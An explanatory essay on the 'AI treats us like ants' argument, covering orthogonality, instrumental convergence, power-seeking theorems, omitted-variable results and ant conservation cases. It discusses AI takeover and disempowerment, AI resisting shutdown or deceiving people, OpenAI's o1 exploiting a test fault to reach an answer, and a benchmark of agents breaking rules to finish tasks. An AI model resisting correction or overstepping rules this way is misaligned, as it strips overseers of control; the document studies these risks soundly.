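# Could a far more capable AI disregard human interests as people disregard ants, and how timelines affect that risk

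## The comparison with ants and the argument it stands for

The ant comparison is an argument by analogy about the risks of very advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who build a dam or an office block destroy whatever anthills lie in the way, and they do it without any ill will towards ants. An AI that stood as far above people as people stand above ants might do the same to humanity in the course of some project of its own. The physicist Stephen Hawking put the comparison this way in 2015, and the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris took it up in a popular talk a year later. It is still in use: in October 2026 an American campaign group widened it to animals in general, in Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*

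Hawking made the comparison with ants while answering questions from Reddit users, and the physicist Max Tegmark reproduced his answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). A teacher of AI had written that classes always ended up discussing the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, whereas the real danger was complicated software doing unforeseen things. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent the worry. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project need not hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley that the reservoir will fill, "too bad for the ants". Hawking repeated the passage almost word for word in his last book, which the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen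 Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes.

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), a talk at the TEDSummit conference, Harris said that people do not hate ants and sometimes take care to step over them. But when ants are in the way of a new building, he said, "We annihilate them without a qualm" (quoted in Davey, *Sam Harris TED Talk*, 2016). He argued that it would make no difference whether the machines were conscious. Harris also went further than Hawking, because he thought that, given a large enough gap in competence, even the slightest divergence between the machines' goals and human ones could destroy people. The ant example does not support so strong a claim, since the goals of ants and people have almost nothing in common, yet most anthills are still standing.

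Both men were arguing against the idea that a machine would turn on its makers out of hatred. AI developers are trying to make machines competent, and nobody is trying to make them hateful, so only the hatred would need explaining. The engineer wants to build a dam, has the means to build it, and harms the ants because there seems to be no reason to put it somewhere else.

Writers often use several terms loosely, but the argument depends on keeping them distinct. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best people in practically every field. (This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*.) An AI is misaligned when it has goals that go against what its developers and users intend. Misalignment can be trivial. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes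 that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. Indifference is a much more specific condition, in which an AI gives human welfare no weight, positive or negative. This is roughly the engineer's attitude to the anthill. An AI with slight care has a very small but real preference that existing people survive or get what they want.

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth, but people could still meet different fates. They could go extinct, or they could survive but no longer decide their own future, which is called disempowerment. In the comparison with ants, a colony flooded by the reservoir corresponds to extinction, while a colony that lives on the power station's lawn until someone wants the space is closer to disempowerment.

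### Why a capable AI might not care, and why it would still want resources

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence and final goals (the things an agent values for their own sake) can vary independently, so nearly any degree of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it counters a natural reply to Hawking, that a mind clever enough to outthink everyone would also be wise enough to be kind. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That skill doesn't determine an agent's ends, so a superb planner could care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he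 thinks the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because an agent might plan flawlessly and still lack the faculty for understanding them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist physically as well as in theory.

The second idea is meant to explain why an AI that cares only about pi might still do harm. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. It also has a reason to get more computers and energy, which would improve its play, and no particular reason to care who gets hurt. Nobody has to give it a survival instinct or a desire for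 wealth. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and claims that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He acknowledges exceptions in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), such as the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems. Hawking cited Omohundro when a biologist asked why a machine that had never evolved would compete with anyone for anything.

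Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, such as survival, better technology and more resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an AI seeks. An AI that has to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but a tiny gain is enough if using the resources sacrifices nothing the AI cares about. Bostrom concludes from the two ideas together that the pi-calculating AI might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and would stop as soon as it expected to produce more by destroying people.

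### The argument in numbered form

Without the ants, the argument runs as follows:

1. People build an AI far more capable than themselves.
2. That AI gives human welfare little or no weight.
3. Its projects conflict with what people need.
4. People cannot stop it.
5. So people come to harm.

An AI that cares "little" about people, as the second premise puts it, might still spare them if doing so required only a small sacrifice. The conclusion therefore follows only where the AI values what it gains from its project more than it values avoiding the harm.

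The premises also have to all be true together. If each of the first four had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 41% chance of coming true by this route (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are only an illustration, and AI could also harm people in other ways, for instance because someone ordered it to.

Hawking and Harris also argued that a distant arrival date is no reason to ignore the problem. Hawking wrote that learning to build beneficial AI might take decades, and Davey reports that Harris said fifty years is not much time for such a challenge.

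The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a longer and more careful argument for a similar conclusion, which Thorstad sets out premise by premise. The first premises are that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents by 2070, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The remaining premises are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this will scale up to the full disempowerment of humanity, and that this disempowerment will be a catastrophe. The main difference from the ant version is the step about power, because the AI agents must seek power over people, while engineers already have power over ants.

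### Which premises need support of their own

The comparison shows that the conclusion can follow from the premises without any hatred, but it doesn't show that the premises are true of AI. The story of the dam assumes them all from the start: the engineers exist, they do not care about ants, the nest is in the valley, and the ants are helpless.

Support for the first premise, that people will build such an AI, has grown considerably since 2015. Harris derived it from three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will go on improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. The critics in Undark's account replied that AI worked only at specific tasks, such as driving or winning at *Jeopardy!*, and that nobody knew how to begin engineering a superintelligence. Later developments have weakened that reply. AI has since produced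 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) describes the proof as sending the mathematical world into disarray. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024), the leading companies' stated goal is AI that can do anything a human can do, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) treats superintelligence as something to plan for.

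The second premise, that the AI would give people little or no weight, is much more contested. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not establish it, because the thesis is about which minds are possible, and a possible mind may never be built. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes even the claim that intelligence and values are separable, arguing that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be right about organisms, but it is not very reassuring, since an intelligence shaped around its own needs could still give no weight to anyone else's. Cases of the strong looking after the weak give better grounds for hope. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, points in Time's *Ilya Sutskever* to human babies, whose far more capable parents care deeply about them. But neither this example nor the comparison with ants shows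 which of these possible outcomes training will produce.

To see what training has produced so far, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will follow a badly worded goal without understanding what people meant by it. It is weaker evidence that AI will care about what people value, because a system can know what people value without valuing it, which is the separation Bostrom has in mind. Thorstad himself notes that a system bent on disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce its plan.

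Instrumental convergence is meant to support the third premise, that the AI's projects would conflict with what people need. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a good objection to anyone who argues from the usefulness of power alone. But Thorstad holds back because he cares about other people, and an indifferent AI would not have that reason to hold back. His objection therefore bears mostly on whether the AI will be indifferent.

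There is also a mathematical version of the dispute. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and asks what an observer could predict about it while knowing nothing of its goals. Let $\mathcal{L}(t)$ be the set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes, that the agent can obtain from position $t$. The value of the position to the agent is that of the best lottery on offer:

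$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l)$$

If position A offers every lottery that position B offers and some others, then $u(A) \geq u(B)$ whatever the agent's goals are, because adding options cannot make the best one worse. In that sense, more power is never a disadvantage and the convergence claim is true.

But many positions do not rank so neatly. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and then draws evenly from the other nine. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving the other nine at 1 in 12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless will prefer the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless will prefer the second, which gives it 3/12 rather than 1/9.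 Neither position gives more power in a sense that would let an observer predict which one an agent will choose. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts little about agents with many rivals, but considerably more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything suits almost any goal. A superintelligence with no equals would be much closer to the agent with near-absolute power.

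All of this assumes that the AI consistently pursues goals, which real systems may not do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) and found that most did not fully use their abilities to pursue a goal they had been given. Most estimated the height of a block from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was part of a larger task. The models date from early 2025, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix this weakness, so the result is better evidence about those models than about a superintelligence.

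The comparison is weakest on the fourth premise, that people could not stop the AI. People design AI systems and can decide not to build one, or to build it more slowly, whereas ants did not design the engineers and cannot read the plans for the dam. In its November statement, OpenAI calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the limits to rise only as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow, as Landymore reports. If such a limit held, the argument would fail at its first premise, and no one would need to stop the AI.

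But people's power to interfere also gives a misaligned AI a reason to act against them that no engineer has for acting against ants. Bostrom notes that people might be threats to such an AI as well as physical resources for it. Tarsney points out that agents who want the same thing can each have complete power over the outcome, as when friends all want to order the same pizza. But when agents want different things and neither will defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the other cannot prevent it. A misaligned AI that people could still switch off would therefore have a motive to disempower them even if it had no use for anything they owned.

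## What people's treatment of ants and other animals does and does not show

People kill ants but have not come close to wiping them out. The dam in Hawking's example floods a single valley, and ants live almost everywhere else too. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) estimates that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, give or take 5 quadrillion. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) puts that at roughly 2.5 million ants for every living person. By dry weight, ants outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined and weigh about a fifth as much as humanity.

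The estimate relies on 465 studies in which researchers sifted ants out of measured patches of leaf litter or caught them in traps sunk into the ground. Schultheiss and colleagues scaled up the litter counts for each type of landscape, which gave about 3 quadrillion ants foraging on the ground. Most of the total comes from the estimates they then added for ants in trees and the many that stay inside the nest. Fayle and Klimes think the true number could well be higher, because soils and treetops are hard to sample. It could also be lower, because ecologists probably prefer to study undisturbed places, while people have modified 55% of the world's ice-free land. The count may therefore miss some of the harm people have already done.

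### What is reducing insect numbers

A single count of the world's ants cannot show whether their numbers are falling. Schultheiss and colleagues cite a growing number of local studies that found alarming falls in insect numbers. They name habitat destruction, changes in land use, invasive species and climate change among the causes, and their popular account, *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants* (2022), adds the use of chemicals. The global trend is much less clear. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates the biomass of all the insects, spiders and similar animals on land at about 300 million tonnes, as a baseline for measuring future decline. Without an older baseline, nobody can say what share of the world's ants people have destroyed.

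Construction is unlikely to be the main cause, although Schultheiss and colleagues do not rank the causes. Buildings and roads cover only a small part of the land that people have altered, and most of the rest is farmland, pasture and managed forest. Cities are bad for ants. Traps in urban green spaces caught about a sixth as many as traps in savannas, although savannas are naturally full of ants. Plantations also have fewer ants than forests, as Fayle and Klimes note, and they cover far more land than building sites do. The typical case is therefore probably someone who ploughs a field or plants oil palms without thinking about ants at all, rather than the engineer who knowingly floods an anthill.

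### When people go out of their way to spare ants

German law sometimes requires builders to protect ants. It forbids killing animals of a specially protected species or destroying the places where they breed and rest, according to LUBW, the environment agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg. Berger (2024), in *Die fabelhafte Welt der Waldameisen*, a talk at a conference on environmental protection in railway projects, says that all native mound-building wood ants have this status. Many received it because their numbers had fallen in recent decades (Nationalpark Hunsrück-Hochwald, 2024). Stadt Schwandorf, a Bavarian town, tells builders to search the whole site and mark every nest before work starts, since drivers can't see the mounds under snow.

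In 2021, Landsberg am Lech, another Bavarian town, wanted to clear woodland for a business park. Surveyors found 21 wood ant nests there, and *Bebauungsplan Frauenwald V Ameisenumsiedlung 2021* (Königsdorfer, Lober and Bauer, 2021) describes how workers moved them. Two nests turned out to be empty. Workers took the other 19 apart by hand, layer by layer, and drove them in sealed barrels to another wood that the town owned. Some mounds were 1.5 metres high and 2 metres across. The queens were probably living among the tree roots, so the workers sawed out the roots and moved them too. At the new site they built a core of branches for each nest, put blocks of sugary bee feed underneath and poured a ring of sugar around it. Ants left behind kept resettling in the old wood, and the workers had to keep going back for them. By September the new site had 18 established nests rather than 19, because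 some colonies had been merged and one had been split.

Königsdorfer and colleagues do not give a cost, but they recorded work on 14 days. Even with a permit, a survey and consultants included, the total must be a tiny part of the cost of a business park.

Moving a nest can cost a developer more in delay than in labour. In July 2025 a wood ant nest was found on a site in the south of Berlin where a developer was planning 2,500 flats. The Berliner's *Construction of 2,500 Berlin apartments blocked… by ants?* reports that the conservation authority refused permission to move it that year, because nests there must be moved between mid-March and mid-May to give the colony time to prepare for winter. (In Landsberg, workers were still moving nests in late July.) The developer had already had to relocate 993 sand lizards, according to BERLINboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025). A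 later article in the magazine, *Wenn Ameisen das Bautempo bestimmen*, reports that the nest had abruptly stopped the project and that the developer was selling up.

The city government gives a different account. When two members of the Berlin parliament asked about the ants (Brychcy and Zillich 2026, *Nach Teilrückzug des Investors*), it replied that a single anthill was no obstacle to the project as a whole, which was keeping to its agreed deadlines. By June the new co-owner had announced the start of work, with about 36 hectares for development and 61 left as pasture (Wöhr + Bauer 2026). The project had been in preparation for 14 years, and the ants were at most one of many complications.

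These cases are good evidence that a little concern can be enough to protect something when sparing it requires little sacrifice. Most Germans presumably give little thought to wood ants, and the Berlin developer regarded the nest as a nuisance, yet the law still protected it. But the law works because the authorities have power over developers. After an AI takeover, no authority would have power over the AI, so it would spare people only if it cared about them at least slightly or had some other reason to do so.

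Animals that people spare can still lose their habitat. Before building its car factory near Berlin, Tesla had to relocate forest ants, reptiles and bats, as The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) reports. The project still felled about 500,000 trees, according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Gigafactory Near Berlin Saw 500,000 Trees Felled*. An AI that treated people this way might move them somewhere safe and take their land, which would disempower them but not drive them extinct.

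This concern doesn't extend to all ants. Wood ants are useful as well as rare. Berger says that one species can kill up to 100,000 animals in a day, including bark beetles that damage forests. For invasive ants, Stadt Karlsruhe suggests in a leaflet that pest controllers inject near-boiling water into the nests twice a week. In *Bekämpfung der invasiven Ameisenart Tapinoma magnum*, Schweickert and Hoher question a state government about one such species, including about power cuts and closed playgrounds. People tend to be much less patient with ants that interfere with their plans, and a misaligned AI might see people as more like invasive ants than wood ants.

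### What happened to other species

Ants are only one precedent, and they may understate the risk. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects a range of precedents to make a starting estimate of the danger from superintelligence, before considering arguments specific to AI. The most relevant is the appearance of a much more capable species. About half of megafauna species (very large animals, such as mammoths) went extinct shortly after people arrived.

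He averages the 50% figure with others. As far as he knows, humans are the only one of the eight living great ape species to have caused other species to go extinct, so he includes the figure for an average great ape, 50% / 8 = 6.25%, and for an average primate, 50% / 450 = 0.11%. With these and other figures, the average for this group of precedents is 6.7% or 0.5% over fifty years, depending on the type of average. He then adds other groups of precedents, such as asteroids and past inventions, and gets averages between 0.03% and 4% for human extinction caused by superintelligence by 2070. His averages for the share of humanity's resources that the AI would control are much higher, about 16% to 26%. He calls the exercise rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final word.

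The conclusion depends heavily on whether the figure is divided by eight, by 450 or not at all. Freitas-Groff quotes Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. This is a fair warning against assuming that any advantage in intelligence brings control. But the ant argument is about an AI that people cannot stop, and such an AI would have much more in common with the first human hunters than with an average ape. For anyone who accepts that people could not stop the AI, the undivided figure is the better guide to what a species with that much power does.

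The undivided figure has a problem too, because people hunted many of these animals, including mammoths, whereas an indifferent AI might only want people's land. Another of Freitas-Groff's precedents suggests that this difference matters. On islands, each new mammal predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eating mammals had no such effect. Freitas-Groff sets the difference aside because in all these cases a species uses its surroundings without regard to its neighbours. That seems too quick, because being eaten is a different danger from being in the way. However, an AI with large building projects could take far more land from people than grazing animals take from birds.

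A more hopeful argument is that relationships between unequal species are rarely disastrous. Some species are useful to each other, as people and bees are, and as people and horses were until engines replaced horses. Others mostly avoid each other, like swimmers and jellyfish, and a great many, like people and plankton, hardly interact. Greater capability would not necessarily make disasters more common, because better technology makes it easier to avoid a rival as well as to destroy one. On this view, people and a misaligned AI would most likely end up coexisting peacefully in one of these ways.

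Part of the problem is that most pairs of species rarely meet, so a tally of pairs will show little harm whatever happens to the pairs that do. An AI that needed land and electricity on Earth would have much closer contact with people than people have with plankton. The tally also records only whether a species survives. Freitas-Groff cites an average fall of 69% in wildlife populations since 1970, and a population can fall that far without disappearing. If 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million or so could easily continue the species, but the deaths would be by far the worst disaster in history.

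The tally also comes from a period in which even the most capable species had limited abilities. Ants live on seeds, sap, other insects and scraps, spread thinly over whole continents, and people have never been able to use all the matter and sunlight that this food depends on. People have used more as their technology improved, and by Freitas-Groff's figures they now use about half of all land. He considers what would happen if that share grew to 100%, although he notes that growth has slowed. Ants may therefore have survived as much because people lacked the ability to use everything as because they chose not to, and a superintelligence might not have the same limits.

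Better technology also makes it easier to spare others, but someone still has to want to spare them, as the German authorities did. A strictly indifferent AI would avoid people when that happened to be the easiest option, but would not make even a small extra effort to keep them alive.

### How people's position differs from that of ants

Several differences between the two cases affect how much the comparison can say about AI, and they do not all point the same way.

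- People build the AI and choose how to train it, whereas ants had no influence on the human brain. This is probably the most important difference in people's favour, but only if training can give an AI some concern for people, which is uncertain.
- Today's AI systems learn from human writing, so a superintelligence that grew out of them would know what people want and what hurts them in far more detail than any engineer knows about ants. A lot of that writing also urges kindness to the weak. Some of it records how people have actually treated the weak, including animals, so the difference helps people on the whole but guarantees nothing.
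- People can talk to the AI. They can object, explain what they need and make offers, while nobody can do any of this with ants (which is one reason people have never traded with them). The AI can talk back, though, and might deceive people or turn them against each other.
- People could build a rival AI, and ants could never build a rival engineer. This gives people some bargaining power while they still control the factories and data centres. It also gives the first AI a reason to stop them before they use it, so it is hard to say which way this one cuts.
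- Human needs are much larger and easier to disrupt. A wood ant colony can live on a patch of ground with food nearby, and in Landsberg the ants that the workers had missed resettled the old wood more than forty times in two months. Billions of people depend on harvests, power grids and transport that cannot stop for long. An AI could kill a great many of them just by taking the electricity for itself, which makes people worse off than ants.
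- People keep the planet fit for ants without trying to, because both need breathable air, mild temperatures and growing plants. Machines do not need any of these, so an AI that looked after its own surroundings would not automatically be looking after people's.

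## Why pursuing a goal hard damages whatever the goal leaves out

A machine can ruin things people value simply because its goal leaves them out. Suppose a delivery company uses a program to schedule its drivers for the shortest possible delivery times, but forgets to account for their sleep. Every hour of sleep delays a parcel, so the schedule that scores best leaves almost no time for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises an objective (the quantity it maximises or minimises) that depends on only some of the variables, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

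### The omitted-variable result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this pattern must end badly. In its model, a person cares about $L$ features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot's objective counts just $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, because nobody can write down everything they care about.

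The result depends mainly on three assumptions. First, the attributes compete for shared resources. A state of the world $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Second, each attribute has a minimum value. Third, the robot keeps raising its score until it reaches the maximum, or without end if there is no maximum.

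Therefore, if the robot ever settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to raise its score, so it would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since people might live perfectly well with some things at their minimum. The main theorem covers the cases where they cannot. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. (Formally, for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states at least as good as $u$ is compact.) Then, if a missing attribute can fall far enough, the robot will end up with an outcome at least as bad as any you name. This is true whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it leaves at least one out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell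 show that the condition holds, under some technical assumptions, when further increases in each attribute matter less and less relative to the resources they take, as with food and money for most people.

Their illustration is a website that recommends videos or posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure. The site improves at first, then the gains level off, and it ends up worse than when it started because the system keeps taking attention away from variety and well-being. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

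### A worked example

A smaller case shows the numbers. Two goods, $a$ and $b$, share 100 units of resources, and their true value to people is

$$V = \ln a + \ln b, \qquad a + b = 100$$

The logarithms make each extra unit of a good worth less than the one before, and make the value fall without limit as either good approaches zero. For example, $a$ could be factory output and $b$ food. The derivative $1/a - 1/(100 - a)$ is zero at $a = 50$, so the best split is 50 of each.

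A system that counts only $a$ moves everything to $a$. Since $V = \ln(ab)$, any split is exactly as good for people as having $\sqrt{ab}$ units of each good, so the fall in $\sqrt{ab}$ measures the damage in units of the goods.

| Units of a | Units of b | True value | As good for people as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 50 of each |
| 60 | 40 | 7.78 | 49 of each |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 | 40 of each |
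| 90 | 10 | 6.80 | 30 of each |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | about 10 of each |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 | about 1 of each |

Most of the harm comes as the system nears the maximum, where it gains least. Going from 90 to 99 units of $a$ raises its score by 10% and takes away two thirds of what people had left, while going from 99 to 99.99 raises its score by only 1% and removes about nine tenths of the remainder. A system that stopped slightly short of the maximum would do far less damage, but one that counts only $a$ has no reason to stop there.

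Suppose someone adds a rule that $b$ must never fall below 20. The system goes to 80 and 20, which is worse than the best split but tolerable. Because the system will sit exactly at the minimum, whoever writes the rule has to choose the right number, and they have to know that $b$ exists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a version that doesn't require listing what to protect, in which the robot must leave everything outside its objective as it found it. If the world starts with 30 units of $a$, 50 of $b$ and 20 unused, the robot turns the unused 20 into $a$ and people are better off. They prove that any increase in the robot's score then benefits people, but they expect it to be hard to build a robot that avoids affecting a large and unknown set of things.

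People also lose almost nothing if the system stops when it has enough. If it stops at 60 units of $a$, they get 40 units of $b$. But this depends on how the limit compares with what is available, and a limit of 99.9 units would be nearly as bad as no limit.

People can also keep changing the objective. If the split starts at 10 and 90, a system that counts only $a$ helps until it reaches 50 and 50, and someone can switch it off there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular corrections can guarantee improvement if the system doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or prevent them from changing its objective. If the system might waste resources, the only safe policy in their model is to switch it off immediately. These conditions are much easier to meet with a recommendation system than with a superintelligence. The possibility of correction is a good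 reason to doubt the ant argument's assumption that people cannot stop the AI, but it offers no protection if that assumption is true.

### Where the model may not fit

In the model, everything competes with everything else, which is too strong an assumption. A factory owner who cares only about output still feeds the workers if hungry workers produce less. An AI that depended on people would likewise have a reason to look after them, but only while it needed them, as with Bostrom's pi-calculating AI.

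*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, disputes Russell's observation. It argues that a system will push the variables its goal omits to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. The objection has some merit. Stripping away forests might change the weather in ways that ruin the AI's own project, and a sensible AI would take that into account. But this kind of caution protects people only when harming them might also harm the project, and it would tend to weaken as the AI learned more. In some cases caution could even make things worse, because people are unpredictable and an AI seeking reliable results might prefer to remove them.

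An objective that leaves nothing out can still go wrong if it also rewards a step toward the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a final goal worth $M$ but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The agent can instead stay at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. Staying there has a true reward of zero, but suppose the designers mistakenly give it $M/20$. Averaged over time, staying now earns more reward than reaching the goal, so the agent stays forever. An AI that developers rewarded slightly for gathering money or computers might similarly come to gather them for their own sake. The example was designed to produce this failure, so it shows that a small error can be enough, but not how often it would be.

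### Whether an AI would push that hard

The theorem assumes that the robot optimises completely. Most people don't pursue their goals that hard. They earn enough to live comfortably, then spend the evening watching television, and it seems natural to hope for an AI that would also stop once it had done well enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against this hope in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). His simplest argument is that companies would not stop at an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, some other company would carry on. A world with many easygoing AIs is therefore safe only if nobody also builds an ambitious one.

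Yudkowsky also thinks that training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent. OpenAI trained its o1 model by rewarding chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught it to notice its mistakes and try something else. In a computer security test before o1's release, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start because of a fault. The model found a second fault in the test set-up and used it to start a fresh copy of the program and get the answer directly. Yudkowsky sees the same tenacity in Stockfish, a chess program that defends every pawn, though it has no feelings about pawns. Programmers could build a version that gave pawns away when a win was certain, but that would take extra work.

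This is right about persistence on a task, and OpenAI has good reason to want more of it. It is less clear that such persistence turns into a desire for everything within reach. Customers want an agent that finishes the job without wrecking their other files, so developers have a reason to train for both. But customers can only complain about damage they notice, so this training would teach an AI to avoid visible harm while the objective still left out harm that nobody sees.

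One alternative is to give an AI limited goals, so that it wants only a certain amount of something, or wants it only until a set date. Yudkowsky replies that a satisficer, an AI content with "good enough", might build a maximiser, an AI that always wants more, because the maximiser would also deliver a good enough result. For an AI that tries to minimise effort, this might even be the easiest option. But the argument shows only that a satisficer would have no objection to building a maximiser. It would also accept countless other plans, most of them much easier, and designers have some influence over which acceptable plan it picks. Bostrom's example of an AI that is meant to make 32 paperclips and keeps checking that it has really made them is a more serious problem for limited goals, because it needs no second AI.

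Yudkowsky's other argument about limits seems stronger. Training might leave an AI with a jumble of a hundred different desires, and a single open-ended one would always give it some use for more energy. If each desire had a 2% chance of being open-ended, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was would be about 87%. Independence is doubtful, since the same training shapes all the desires, but the AI's use for energy would still be limited only if every one of its desires was. An open-ended desire could be weak, however, and an AI with some concern for people might not let it override that concern.

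He adds that the unambitious behaviour of ordinary people is poor evidence about how minds with vastly more power would behave, because nobody has ever offered ordinary people that much power. Likewise, an AI system that seeks little while it can get little may be modest, or it may never have had a reason to want more.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace these intuitions with proofs. The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The basic idea is to count goals. If an agent has ten possible final outcomes, somebody might switch it off in one of them, while the other nine require it to stay on. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal would treat each outcome as equally likely to be the one it prefers, which gives a 90% chance that the preferred outcome requires staying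 on.

The theorems use symmetry to extend this to more complicated situations. Swapping the rewards of different outcomes turns any goal that makes switching off the best choice into goals that make staying on the best choice. If staying on leaves more outcomes within reach, including a copy of everything available after switching off, at least as many of the rearranged goals favour staying on as favour switching off. For most goals, counted this way, the best plan is therefore to keep more options open.

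The result covers all the goals that could be written down, but training does not pick goals at random. Nearly all of those goals assign reward to outcomes arbitrarily, in ways no company would want. If companies successfully trained their systems to accept being switched off, the count of possible goals would be irrelevant. The original theorems also concern agents that always find the best plan. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the approach to many less perfect decision-makers, provided that someone can redirect them towards a wide enough range of outcomes.

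In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the random goals for the sake of argument. He finds that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and make choices that give it more choices later. He does not find a similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad's distinction between seeking power and seeking it to the point of catastrophe applies here too, since an agent can keep its options open by staying switched on and saving some money, without disempowering humanity.

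These criticisms seem right about what the theorems prove. The theorems make it less surprising that a badly trained AI might resist being switched off, and someone who had expected most goals to be harmless should become more worried. But the theorems cannot show that the AI would give people little or no weight, which is the second premise of the ant argument. Assessing that premise requires looking at what training does.

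### What current agents do when a rule is in the way

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Several groups have tested what agents do when they can finish a task only by breaking a rule.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling an agent to persist makes it break more rules. In each of its 97 scenarios, set in seven imaginary organisations with staff, documents and chat, the agent could not both finish the job and follow a rule. In one, a research grant needed two signatures before payment but had only one. The rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in a company document that the agent had to read. In half of the matched runs, the researchers told the agent not to stop until the job was fully done, and an automatic message sent it back to work when it stopped early.

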